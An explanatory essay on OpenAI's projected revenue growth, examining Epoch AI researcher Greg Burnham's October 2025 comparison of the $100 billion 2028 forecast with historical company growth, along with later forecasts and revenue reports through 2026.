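# Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's projected revenue growth

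## OpenAI's revenue and forecasts before October 2025

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, told investors in 2025 that it expected its revenue to grow from about $13 billion that year to about $100 billion in 2028. In October 2025, Greg Burnham, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, compared this forecast with the growth of the fastest-growing US companies and found none that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Burnham asked how unusual the forecast was and what the consequences of missing it would be, but he did not predict that OpenAI would fail.

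### Epoch AI and its company data

Epoch AI studies trends in artificial intelligence and publishes free data on AI models, chip clusters and companies. Burnham's analysis appeared in its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. Erdil (2024) described the series in *Announcing Gradient Updates* as less formal than a paper or technical report but more substantial than a news brief.

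Shortly before Burnham wrote, Epoch AI opened a database of AI companies, which it presented in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025). The database covers revenue, funding, valuations, staff, product use and spending on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need). *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) listed seven companies and 30 revenue records; by December 2026 the database had 11 companies and 74 revenue records. Epoch's staff take the figures from company statements and press reports and rate their confidence in each one, ranking a company's own announcement above a journalist's unnamed source. Epoch warns users not to treat any single entry as completely reliable.

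### Revenue and annualized revenue

Revenue is the money a company books from sales over a period, here a calendar year unless otherwise stated. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the sales from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the year, sometimes much higher.

Suppose a company sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February, and so on up to $12 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $78 million. Its run rate in December is twelve times $12 million, or $144 million. The company has not yet earned that $144 million, but would earn it over the next year if monthly sales stayed at December's level.

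OpenAI's figures show the same gap between booked revenue and run rate. The company booked about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. In June it announced a run rate of $10 billion, according to *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion* (Paoli, 2025). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion, and its run rate at the end of December was $21.4 billion, according to a press report that Reuters relayed. Growth is enough to explain most of the gap, though Gizmodo suggested "funky business math" as the reason for a mismatch of this kind. A company whose sales grow smoothly by a factor of 3.2 over the year, and that ends it at a run rate of $21.4 billion, will have booked about $12.6 billion.

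Some reports use a narrower measure, annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. OpenAI's $10 billion figure from June 2025 excluded one-time deals and licensing income from Microsoft, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s revenue almost doubles to $10 billion*. Epoch expects the two measures to be close for most AI companies. Companies also differ in whether they count the full price of sales made through a cloud partner as revenue or only their own share.

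OpenAI forecast $100 billion in revenue for the full year 2028. The fair starting point for measuring growth toward that figure is its full-year 2025 revenue of $13 billion, not the $21.4 billion run rate it had reached by the end of 2025.

### Growth up to August 2025

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $28 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month of the year. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting firm, estimates $1 billion for 2023 and $3.7 billion for 2024. The firmest numbers, for 2024 and 2025, come from OpenAI's audited accounts, which Ed Zitron, a technology writer and harsh critic of the AI industry, obtained in June 2026 and the Financial Times verified. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025.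 The growth multiple, one year's revenue divided by the previous year's, was about 3.7× in 2024 and 3.5× in 2025. Burnham did not have the audited figures, and in October 2025 the $13 billion was still OpenAI's target for the year.

Epoch AI fitted a curve to the run rate, which had risen from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. If revenue multiplies by the same factor every year, it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch compared one such line with a line of two joined segments, each with its own slope. A bent line can always fit at least as closely as a straight one, because it has more freedom, so Epoch chose between them with the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that charges a price for every extra parameter:

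BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lower score is preferred. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, a second slope and the date of the bend. With a dozen data points, for example, and normally distributed errors, it would have to cut the squared error by about a third to get the lower score.

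A line with a bend at the end of 2023 fit OpenAI's revenue best. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8× a year from March to December 2023 (90% interval 9.5 to 20.0) and 3.2× a year from then to August 2025 (3.0 to 3.4).

The test can support the conclusion that growth slowed after the burst that followed ChatGPT's release, and that the reported figures after 2023 lay close to a single line. But the narrow interval around 3.2× may understate the uncertainty. Epoch produced it by drawing 5,000 random samples from the same few data points, which captures the scatter among the reports but not an error they all share, such as one caused by a company's habit of announcing its run rate after good months. The reports also differ on the run rate at the start of 2025. Epoch has $5 billion, while Digital Watch gives $5.5 billion for December 2024. With so few points, the test could easily have missed a mild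 slowdown during 2024 and 2025.

The fitted growth rate of 3.2× a year worked well over a few months. It takes $13 billion in August to about $21 billion in December, very close to the $21.4 billion that Reuters relayed. It is a much weaker guide over three years, and OpenAI itself did not expect the rate to last. Growth at that rate from $13 billion in 2025 would have brought revenue to about $425 billion in 2028, more than four times the company's forecast.

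### The projections

The $100 billion revenue forecast first appeared in 2024, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected to reach that figure in 2029, later than more recent forecasts. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, attributes the number to the newspaper's unnamed sources, while The Daily Upside attributes it to internal documents that Times reporters had seen.

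In April 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had shown current and potential investors a higher forecast, with revenue of $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* (2025) quotes the opening of that report. Some commentators put the 2029 figure at $129 billion. By the third quarter OpenAI had raised its forecast again. Muppidi first reported the increase in The Information in September, in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029*. The Decoder, which had published year-by-year figures for the April forecast, did the same for the new one in *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

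| Year | April 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast | Growth multiple in the September forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $13 billion | – |
| 2026 | $29 billion | $30 billion | 2.3× |
| 2027 | $54 billion | $60 billion | 2.0× |
| 2028 | $86 billion | about $100 billion | 1.7× |
| 2029 | $125 billion | $145 billion | 1.5× |
| 2030 | $174 billion | about $200 billion | 1.4× |

Within about a year, OpenAI had moved its forecast for reaching $100 billion in revenue from 2029 to 2028. The new forecast required revenue to roughly double each year for three years, with the growth rate slowing as the company grew.

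The expected sources of revenue also changed. Between April and September, OpenAI raised its 2028 forecast for ChatGPT from about $38 billion to $50 billion, and for new products and free users from $10 billion to $20 billion. It lowered its forecast for agents, AI software that carries out tasks for customers, from $18 billion to $15 billion. It also lowered its forecast for its API, which lets other firms build OpenAI's models into their own software, from $20 billion to $15 billion. The overall increase therefore came entirely from ChatGPT and a category that had so far brought in almost no revenue. OpenAI hoped to earn about $110 billion from free users between 2026 and 2030, through shopping commissions or possibly advertising.

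These numbers all reached the public second-hand, after OpenAI gave them to investors, The Information obtained them, and other outlets repeated its reporting. Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025) noted that The Information's September story cited no source and that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Spending to Rise to $115B Through 2029* (2025) added that the story did not say how or when shareholders had received the forecast. Because OpenAI was not publicly traded, it did not have to file public accounts that outsiders could use to check such reports. The essay *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* lists this among the limits of its data.

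A company that is raising money also has a reason to forecast optimistically, because investors pay for future sales and a steeper forecast supports a higher share price. In March 2025 OpenAI closed a $40 billion funding round at a valuation that Paoli put at 30 times its annualized revenue, and by September it was raising more capital than any private company in history, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025). This optimism is somewhat limited because investors see the results the next year and can decline to put in more money. The September forecast also included unflattering news for shareholders. OpenAI told them that its cash burn, the amount by which cash spending exceeds cash income, would total $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously expected.

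### Early doubts and the reply

In *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, the technology business writer John Battelle (2025) called the April forecast "fantasy". He calculated that OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by more than 100% a year for five years to go from under $4 billion in 2024 to $129 billion in 2029. By comparison, annual growth was a little over 70% at Google in the five years from 2003, nearly 50% at Facebook in the five years from just before its stock-market listing, and 39% at Apple between 2003 and 2008. Battelle also thought that OpenAI could reach such numbers only by selling advertising, which it was then reportedly avoiding.

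In *Reality Check*, Zitron saw no evidence that OpenAI had an agent it could sell at scale, although the company's 2025 forecast included $3 billion in revenue from agents. That sum appeared to come entirely from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which had promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. Zitron doubted that OpenAI would meet even its 2025 target, and accused reporters of assuming that a company that had doubled or tripled its revenue would continue to do so.

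In an interview about FutureSearch's research, Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim* described $125 billion in revenue by 2029 as plausible in theory but "highly implausible in practice". In May 2025, FutureSearch forecast a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. The $39 billion forecast proved too cautious, since You and Bye put the run rate above $40 billion by August 2026.

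In the summer of 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information argued that recent growth meant projections for the next couple of years had to be taken seriously. OpenAI had just passed a run rate of $10 billion, which put $13 billion for the year within reach. Its rival Anthropic had passed a run rate of $4 billion, compared with a "base case" of $2 billion in revenue for the whole year. OpenAI's target for 2025 had also been rising. *OpenAI expects to earn $12.7 billion in revenue this year*, a 2025 news item, gives the successive figures as $11.6 billion in the New York Times and $12.7 billion from Bloomberg. The Decoder reported that OpenAI ended the year $100 million above its last forecast. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that autumn that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen, though Microsoft is a major investor in the company.

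Zitron was right about some revenue sources but wrong about the total. According to the audited accounts, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, far short of $3 billion. By September, OpenAI had cut its forecast for revenue from agents that year to about $1 billion, but it had also raised its forecast for ChatGPT from $8 billion to $10 billion, which made up the difference. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out that Zitron was still calling $13 billion for 2025 very unlikely in April 2026. Two months later, he published the accounts that confirmed that figure.

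Battelle's objection is harder to answer, because one good year doesn't show whether a forecast for 2028 or 2029 is right. Even from $13 billion in 2025, revenue would have to grow almost 1.8× a year to reach $129 billion in 2029, slightly faster than Google had grown from a base of $1.5 billion. But Battelle had chosen only three companies, and all of them started out much smaller than OpenAI was by the end of 2025.

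## October 2025: the forecast compared with the fastest-growing companies

In his 15 October 2025 post, *OpenAI Is Projecting Unprecedented Revenue Growth*, Burnham searched fifty years of US business for companies that had grown as fast as OpenAI already had, and then for any that had grown as fast as it planned to.

### The climb to $10 billion

OpenAI's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2023 to $13 billion in 2025. Burnham found four US companies whose revenue went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, the ride-hailing company Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna, and the liquefied natural gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Even very successful software companies usually take much longer. Shopify took 18 years to reach $10 billion and ServiceNow took 20, according to the venture investor Tunguz. OpenAI's growth up to 2025 was rare but had precedents, and the forecaster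 Peter Wildeford drew the same conclusion from Epoch's data in *AI is probably not a bubble*.

Of the four, only Google went on to pass $100 billion. Moderna and Cheniere had yet to pass $40 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Moderna's sales came almost entirely from one Covid-19 vaccine and fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to under $7 billion in 2023. Cheniere's sales rose sharply when its first export terminal opened, then depended on gas prices and how fast it could add capacity. Uber was still growing when Burnham wrote.

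Four cases are too few to support a one-in-four estimate of OpenAI's chances. With one success among them, a standard 90% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1% to 75%. OpenAI's business is more like Google's than like a vaccine maker's, which is a reason for optimism, but that reason is based on knowledge of the companies, not on the count.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

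Burnham then looked for companies whose revenue had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion, and found seven US companies that had done so within about a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, while Google took ten. OpenAI forecast that it would do so in three years.

A company's average yearly growth multiple is its final revenue divided by its starting revenue, raised to the power of one over the number of years. For Tesla and Meta, that is 10^(1/7), or about 1.39× a year. To grow from $13 billion to $100 billion in 2028, OpenAI needs (100/13)^(1/3), or about 1.97× a year. At the average pace of Tesla and Meta, OpenAI would have about $35 billion in 2028 and would pass $100 billion in 2032.

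Even in 2028, the slowest year in OpenAI's forecast, revenue would grow faster than the Tesla and Meta average. Burnham put that year's growth at 1.6×, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Revenue Guidance*.

OpenAI was growing at about 3× a year when Burnham wrote, well above the rate the forecast required. He pointed out that one more year of 3× growth would make the forecast much easier to meet in the remaining two years.

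| Growth in 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | Growth then needed in both 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | $39 billion | 1.6× |
| 2.3× (OpenAI's forecast) | $30 billion | 1.8× |
| 2× | $26 billion | 2.0× |
| 1.5× | $19.5 billion | 2.3× |

Some of the growth for 2026 was already close to certain. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's run rate to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025. If sales then stayed flat throughout 2026, revenue for the year would still be about 1.5 times that of 2025. OpenAI could meet its first target, $30 billion in 2026, even if its run rate growth slowed from a factor of 3.2 in the recent past to about 2.2 during the year.

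The forecast is harder to meet in its later years. Growth of 1.6× a year from $39 billion is still faster than Tesla or Meta averaged, and it starts from a base about four times as large. You and Bye describe the slowdown one would naturally expect as AI companies grow, from 3× a year to 2×, then to 1.5×, and then to the 1.2× or 1.3× of mature technology companies. They leave open whether AI will follow this pattern, since growth sped up in 2026. They also don't say when each step would happen, and a one-year delay would be enough for OpenAI to meet the forecast instead of falling far short. If OpenAI had its last 3× year in 2026 and moved down one step each year after that, its 2028 revenue would be about $117 billion. If its growth had already dropped to 2× in 2026, its 2028 revenue would be only about $49 billion. The record of other companies is therefore useful mainly as evidence about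 when growth slows.

### Nvidia

The closest precedent is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Burnham noted that its revenue had slightly more than doubled two years in a row, from a base near $28 billion. Nvidia reported revenue of $27.0 billion for fiscal 2023, $60.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025. Its fiscal year ends in January and is named for the year in which it ends, so the two doublings happened in roughly calendar 2023 and 2024.

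Nvidia was partway through a third year of fast growth when Burnham wrote. It finished that year in January 2026 with revenue of about $215 billion, the figure Tunguz uses.

| | Nvidia | OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year | $27 billion (fiscal 2023) | $13 billion (2025) |
| One year later | $61 billion | $30 billion |
| Two years later | $131 billion | $60 billion |
| Three years later | about $215 billion | about $100 billion |
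| Growth over three years | 8.0× | 7.7× |

Nvidia therefore grew by a slightly larger factor than OpenAI needs to, in the same number of years and from a base twice as large. The gradual slowdown in growth is also similar. Nvidia still does not count as a company that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years, because it first passed $10 billion in fiscal 2019 and stayed below $30 billion until fiscal 2023. But that depends on where Burnham put the thresholds, and Nvidia is still a precedent for a company with more than $10 billion in sales growing almost eightfold in three years.

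Nvidia's data-centre business grew faster still. AIMultiple puts its revenue at $15 billion in fiscal 2023, $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025, a 7.7-fold increase in two years. That exceeds the growth forecast for OpenAI, although the business is a division of Nvidia and not a separate company.

Nvidia's growth may be a limited guide to OpenAI's. Nvidia sold its chips largely to a few very rich customers, and Wildeford notes that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon can pay for their data centres with cash from their other businesses. OpenAI has to earn its revenue from many millions of people and firms. The two cases are also connected, as Nvidia's growth came from technology companies buying chips in expectation of future AI revenue, including OpenAI's. Nvidia's sales are therefore good evidence of how fast companies will invest in AI, but much weaker evidence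 of how fast customers will pay for the results.

### Where $100 billion could come from

Burnham based his view on both growth rates and where so much revenue might come from. He named subscriptions, advertising and shopping revenue won from Google, Meta and Amazon, and the automation of work as possible sources.

OpenAI forecast that ChatGPT would bring in about $50 billion in 2028. At $20 a month, or $240 a year, that would take about 208 million subscribers. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) counted 15.5 million paying consumers in January 2025 and projected 62 million by mid-2027 in its median scenario. More expensive plans and business accounts would reduce the number needed, but OpenAI would still have to sell ChatGPT on a far larger scale than it had by 2025.

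Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, doubted that it could. He told Gradient Flow that he found it hard to imagine tens of millions of people paying $20 a month for long when Google, Meta and others were giving away comparable products. This view is more pessimistic than his firm's median scenario. He was equally sceptical about the API, where customers can switch to a cheaper supplier "on a dime".

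Advertising and shopping look more manageable. OpenAI forecast about $20 billion in 2028 from new products and free ChatGPT users. Wildeford puts the number of free users at over a billion, so this is less than $20 per user a year. Meta's revenue was about $50 per daily user in 2024. OpenAI would need to redirect existing advertising spending, which is usually quicker than creating a new market, but the companies that now receive that money would fight to keep it.

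Automating work could bring in the most revenue, since employers spend far more on wages than on software or advertising. Burnham thought it might take longer than three years. FutureSearch's median scenario had OpenAI earning only $3.7 billion a year from agents by mid-2027, with no AI software engineers on the market. Schwarz nonetheless considered agents the only credible route to very high revenue. He estimated that if OpenAI reached $60 billion to $90 billion in 2027, at least a third would have to come from agents. FutureSearch was too cautious, at least about software. You and Bye connect the AI companies' rapid growth in 2026 with coding agents that became good enough in late 2025.

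The three sources on Burnham's list could conceivably add up to $100 billion without any one of them supplying it all, but the list does not establish that this would happen by 2028. Subscriptions were already growing but still had to grow enormously, and the other two sources had barely started.

### The choice of companies

Burnham's main comparison covers only US companies. He mentioned the drug company Gilead and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, separately. According to FutureSearch, ByteDance's revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years, so it must have grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than six. That is faster than any of the seven US companies, but still slower than OpenAI's forecast unless ByteDance made the second increase in about three years.

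Gilead's sales history shows that a company of OpenAI's size can double its revenue in a year without ever coming near $100 billion. Gilead's sales rose from $11.2 billion in 2013 to $24.9 billion in 2014, after it launched a cure for hepatitis C. They reached $32.6 billion in 2015 but had fallen to about $22 billion by 2018.

The dollar figures in the comparison appear to be adjusted for inflation. Tesla's reported revenue had not reached $100 billion in any year up to 2025, and Google's was $6.1 billion in 2005, three years after its last year below $1 billion. Both companies meet Burnham's thresholds only if their older sales are converted to today's dollars. The adjustment has little effect on the growth OpenAI needs. With inflation of 3% a year, $100 billion in 2028 would be worth about $92 billion in 2025 dollars, and the required growth would fall from 1.97× a year to 1.92×. The adjustment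 matters more for the ranking of past companies. Based on reported sales, Nvidia took six years to go from its first year above $10 billion to its first above $100 billion, one fewer than Meta. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia passed $10 billion a year earlier, so it took seven years.

Annual accounts also make these counts somewhat imprecise, since a company may cross a revenue threshold at any point in the year. This could change a count of six years to seven, but it cannot explain the difference between seven years and three.

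Accounting for mergers would, if anything, strengthen Burnham's finding. Many of the biggest US companies grew through acquisitions or government contracts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). When a company buys another, it immediately adds that company's sales to its own. If Burnham had removed acquired sales from the historical figures, past companies' growth would look slower and OpenAI's forecast would stand out more.

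The bigger difficulty is the step from "unprecedented" to "unlikely". Suppose that n companies had a fair chance to do something and none of them did. The highest success rate that still fits this record at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Several hundred US companies have passed $10 billion in annual sales, but almost none were doubling their sales each year when they did. An insurer or supermarket chain growing by 5% a year had no chance of reaching $100 billion in three years, so its failure to do so is little evidence about OpenAI. Including all of these companies, with n = 300, gives a ceiling of 1% and makes OpenAI's forecast look close to hopeless. If only five companies were in a comparable position, the ceiling rises to 45%.

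You and Bye describe growth above 100% a year as extremely rare for technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI was growing at twice that rate with $13 billion. Burnham's search is strong evidence that the forecast was extraordinary, which is what he set out to establish. It can't be used to estimate the probability that the forecast would come true, because too few past companies resembled OpenAI in 2025.

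### A trend toward faster growth

FutureSearch had looked at similar history in May 2025, measuring how long companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. It found a pattern that favours OpenAI.

| Company | Year of $1 billion | Year of $100 billion | Years needed, by FutureSearch's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 2018 | 28 |
| Amazon | 1997 | 2015 | 18 |
| Google | 2003 | 2017 | 14 |
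| Facebook | 2009 | 2021 | 11 |
| ByteDance | 2017 | 2023 | 6 |

FutureSearch concluded that the time needed to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue had been falling by roughly 40% per decade. If that is right, Burnham's seven-year record is an outdated standard, because later companies should be expected to grow faster. A line through these five cases on a logarithmic scale gives about 4.6 years for a company that reached $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, or about 5.4 years without ByteDance. Either way, OpenAI would reach $100 billion between 2027 and 2029, which would put its forecast roughly on trend.

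Such a trend is plausible because the internet lets a new product reach the whole world within months, and customers no longer need to buy a machine to use it. But the way FutureSearch chose its companies exaggerates the trend. A company that passed $1 billion in 1990 could take 28 years to reach $100 billion and still appear in a list from 2025, but one that passed $1 billion in 2017 could appear only if it took eight years or fewer, because slower companies would not have reached $100 billion yet. Tesla, for example, passed $1 billion in 2013 and was still short of $100 billion in 2025. The list also leaves out Nvidia, which passed $1 billion at about the same time as Google and then took 23 years. Including companies like these would make the trend much less regular. Five cases are also very few for a forecast about a sixth.

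FutureSearch did not rely on the trend for its own forecast. Schwarz thought reaching $100 billion in four years would require the dominance of a monopoly, and he considered that far from assured with so many strong competitors. FutureSearch also projected much faster revenue growth for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. That projection assumes AI keeps improving at its recent rate and agents become reliable at complex office work.

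FutureSearch's actual forecast was a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. In the low scenario, rivals overtake OpenAI, researchers continue to leave, a shortage of data centres limits sales, and revenue peaks in 2026. The high scenario requires agents that can replace some workers in customer service, software engineering and research. FutureSearch combined a simple extrapolation of past revenue with its forecasters' judgement about competitors, lawsuits and new products. Schwarz defended the wide interval as more honest than false precision.

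Unlike Burnham's comparison, FutureSearch's forecast allows a rough estimate of the probability that OpenAI would be on course for its own forecast of $60 billion in revenue for 2027. That would require a run rate of about $60 billion in the middle of that year. If the upper half of FutureSearch's forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of reaching that level was about 17%, far above the 1% that a count of all large companies would suggest. The 17% estimate depends on one firm's judgement, made when OpenAI's run rate was only about $8 billion, and the firm's median has already proved too low.

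## OpenAI's revenue and forecasts since the analysis

About two weeks after Burnham's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion before 2028. When the podcast host Brad Gerstner mentioned 2028 or 2029, Altman answered "How about '27?", according to Ma. To get from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2027, revenue would have to grow almost 2.8× a year for two years, compared with the growth of about 2× a year for three years that Burnham had examined.

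Altman also objected when Gerstner put OpenAI's annual revenue at $13 billion, saying the company was doing "well more" than that. The audited accounts later confirmed the $13 billion figure, but Altman's remark fits the run rate, which would have been about $16 billion by the end of October at Epoch's fitted growth rate. Altman conceded that revenue might fall short of the forecasts if OpenAI could not get enough compute.

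### Higher forecasts for 2030

In February 2026, OpenAI forecast revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*), up from the roughly $200 billion it had forecast the previous September. It hardly changed its forecasts for 2026 and 2027, which were now $30 billion and $62 billion. Those two figures come from *OpenAI's Stunning Financial Trajectory* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source, but they are close to the September forecasts.

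Most of the extra revenue was several years away, so investors could not check it soon. The Information put the 2030 forecast at $284 billion, and one of its writers doubted that anyone could take such a distant figure seriously. The investor Jim Chanos, a well-known sceptic, suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses".

OpenAI expected more than a third of its 2030 revenue to come from advertising, which it had only begun testing in February. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives its advertising forecasts as $2.5 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027, $25 billion for 2028, $53 billion for 2029 and $100 billion for 2030. These add up to about $190 billion, while in September 2025 OpenAI had hoped to earn about $110 billion from free users over the same five years. Its advertising trial reached an annual run rate of $100 million in under two months. To bring in $2.5 billion in 2026,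 advertising would have to average more than 30 times that rate for the rest of the year.

By July, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 had risen again, to $350 billion, and its forecast for 2026 was about $36 billion. These figures come from a Financial Times story about a company presentation, as cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In the same presentation, OpenAI forecast total revenue of about $840 billion from 2026 through 2030, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

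The reported figures do not include a forecast for 2028, but they limit what it could have been. If growth slowed steadily from 2.1× in 2027 to 1.5× in 2030, revenue would be $36 billion in 2026, $76 billion in 2027, $142 billion in 2028, $236 billion in 2029 and $350 billion in 2030, for a total of $840 billion. The 2028 forecast would then be about $140 billion, well above the $100 billion Burnham had examined. A 2028 forecast of $100 billion would fit the total only if revenue then grew more than 2.5× in 2029, which would be an odd jump so late in the period.

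### Revenue during 2026

OpenAI began the year with a revenue run rate of about $21 billion. Its first-quarter revenue was nearly $6 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion.

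| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue | Run rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | nearly $6 billion | – |
| Second | about $6.7 billion | about $29 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | about $50 billion |
| Fourth | about $12.5 billion, if sales stay level | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Revenue growth was very uneven. Revenue rose a little over 10% in the second quarter, an annualized rate of roughly 1.6×, while the annualized rate in the third quarter was about 5×. Third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026).

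At a staff meeting in late July, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, credited the recovery to the new GPT-5.6 models, the ChatGPT Work agent for companies, and the coding tool Codex, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (2026). Taylor admitted OpenAI still had to catch up in coding. He said some heavy users of Anthropic's rival tool, Claude Code, had started looking for alternatives after receiving very large bills.

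Press reports gave several run rates that seem to conflict. Friar said the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Since it was $50 billion at the end of September, it would have been about $29 billion at the end of June. Steady growth between those dates would give about $38 billion in mid-August, but You and Bye put the run rate above $40 billion that month.

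The difference probably arose because press reports of more than $40 billion in mid-August included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. The lower run rates also match the booked revenue. A run rate that climbs smoothly from $29 billion to $50 billion over three months produces about $9.7 billion in sales, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported to investors. All of these numbers ultimately come from OpenAI, so their agreement does not verify them as an audit would.

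### The $70 billion and $50 billion figures for September

On 29 September, Axios reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that it was nearly $50 billion at the end of September. The difference may partly reflect how AI companies count sales made through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

According to You and Bye, OpenAI books sales through cloud companies net and Anthropic books them gross, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company passes $20 of it on to the model's developer. A developer using net accounting books $20 in revenue. If it used gross accounting, it would book $100 in revenue and $80 in costs, so its revenue would be five times as high with the same profit.

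According to the Financial Times, the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI's investors, who were trying to compare the company directly with Anthropic. Whether accounting alone could add $20 billion depends on how much of their sales the cloud companies pass on to OpenAI. If they passed on $20 of every $100, $25 billion a year in cloud sales would be enough. If they passed on $80, it would take $100 billion in cloud sales, which is impossible because OpenAI's $80 billion share would be larger than its entire revenue.

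Dina relays a simpler origin reported by The Information, in which one unnamed investor made an estimate after hearing Friar's statement about 70% growth. Adding 70% to August's $40 billion gives $68 billion. If the investor did that, they mistakenly applied a whole quarter's growth to a mid-quarter figure that was already too high.

The reports also disagree about whether the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) says it did, while a source familiar with the documents told CNN it did not. The $50 billion figure is better because OpenAI gave it to investors and it fits the quarter's booked revenue.

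### Business customers and advertising

OpenAI's revenue growth in 2026 came largely from automating work, the source of revenue that Burnham had expected to take longest. OpenAI credited much of the summer's growth to Codex and ChatGPT Work, which carry out work for their users. Its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, while its total run rate rose 70%.

OpenAI had not foreseen this either. In September 2025 it cut its 2028 forecasts for agents and its API. But revenue from business customers is only a rough measure of automation, because it includes ordinary ChatGPT accounts that companies buy for their staff.

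Advertising remained a small part of OpenAI's business. Even the full $2.5 billion it had forecast would be about 7% of its 2026 revenue. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune in December that advertising was "scaling rapidly" but gave no amount. Burnham's idea that OpenAI might win large sums from Google, Meta and Amazon has therefore barely been tested so far.

### The stall in October and November

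In October OpenAI told investors that it expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly through sales to businesses. This forecast is separate from the disputed $70 billion figure for September. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

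The two reports are consistent. If the run rate had grown steadily from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December, it would have been about $63 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% below that. Reaching the $70 billion target would now take 40% growth in one month. A run rate of $70 billion would have kept OpenAI close to the 3.2× yearly growth that Epoch fitted to the period before August 2025. If the run rate ends the year at $50 billion, it will have grown about 2.3× from $21.4 billion in December 2025.

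The Journal's sources blamed the stall partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester praised its ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Forlini also mentions strong new models from Google and Amazon, but these can explain little of the stall because Google's came out in late November and Amazon's in December. Price cuts are another possible cause. 鲍 reported in September that OpenAI had cut its prices sharply to win business customers, and a company can sell more after such a cut without earning more.

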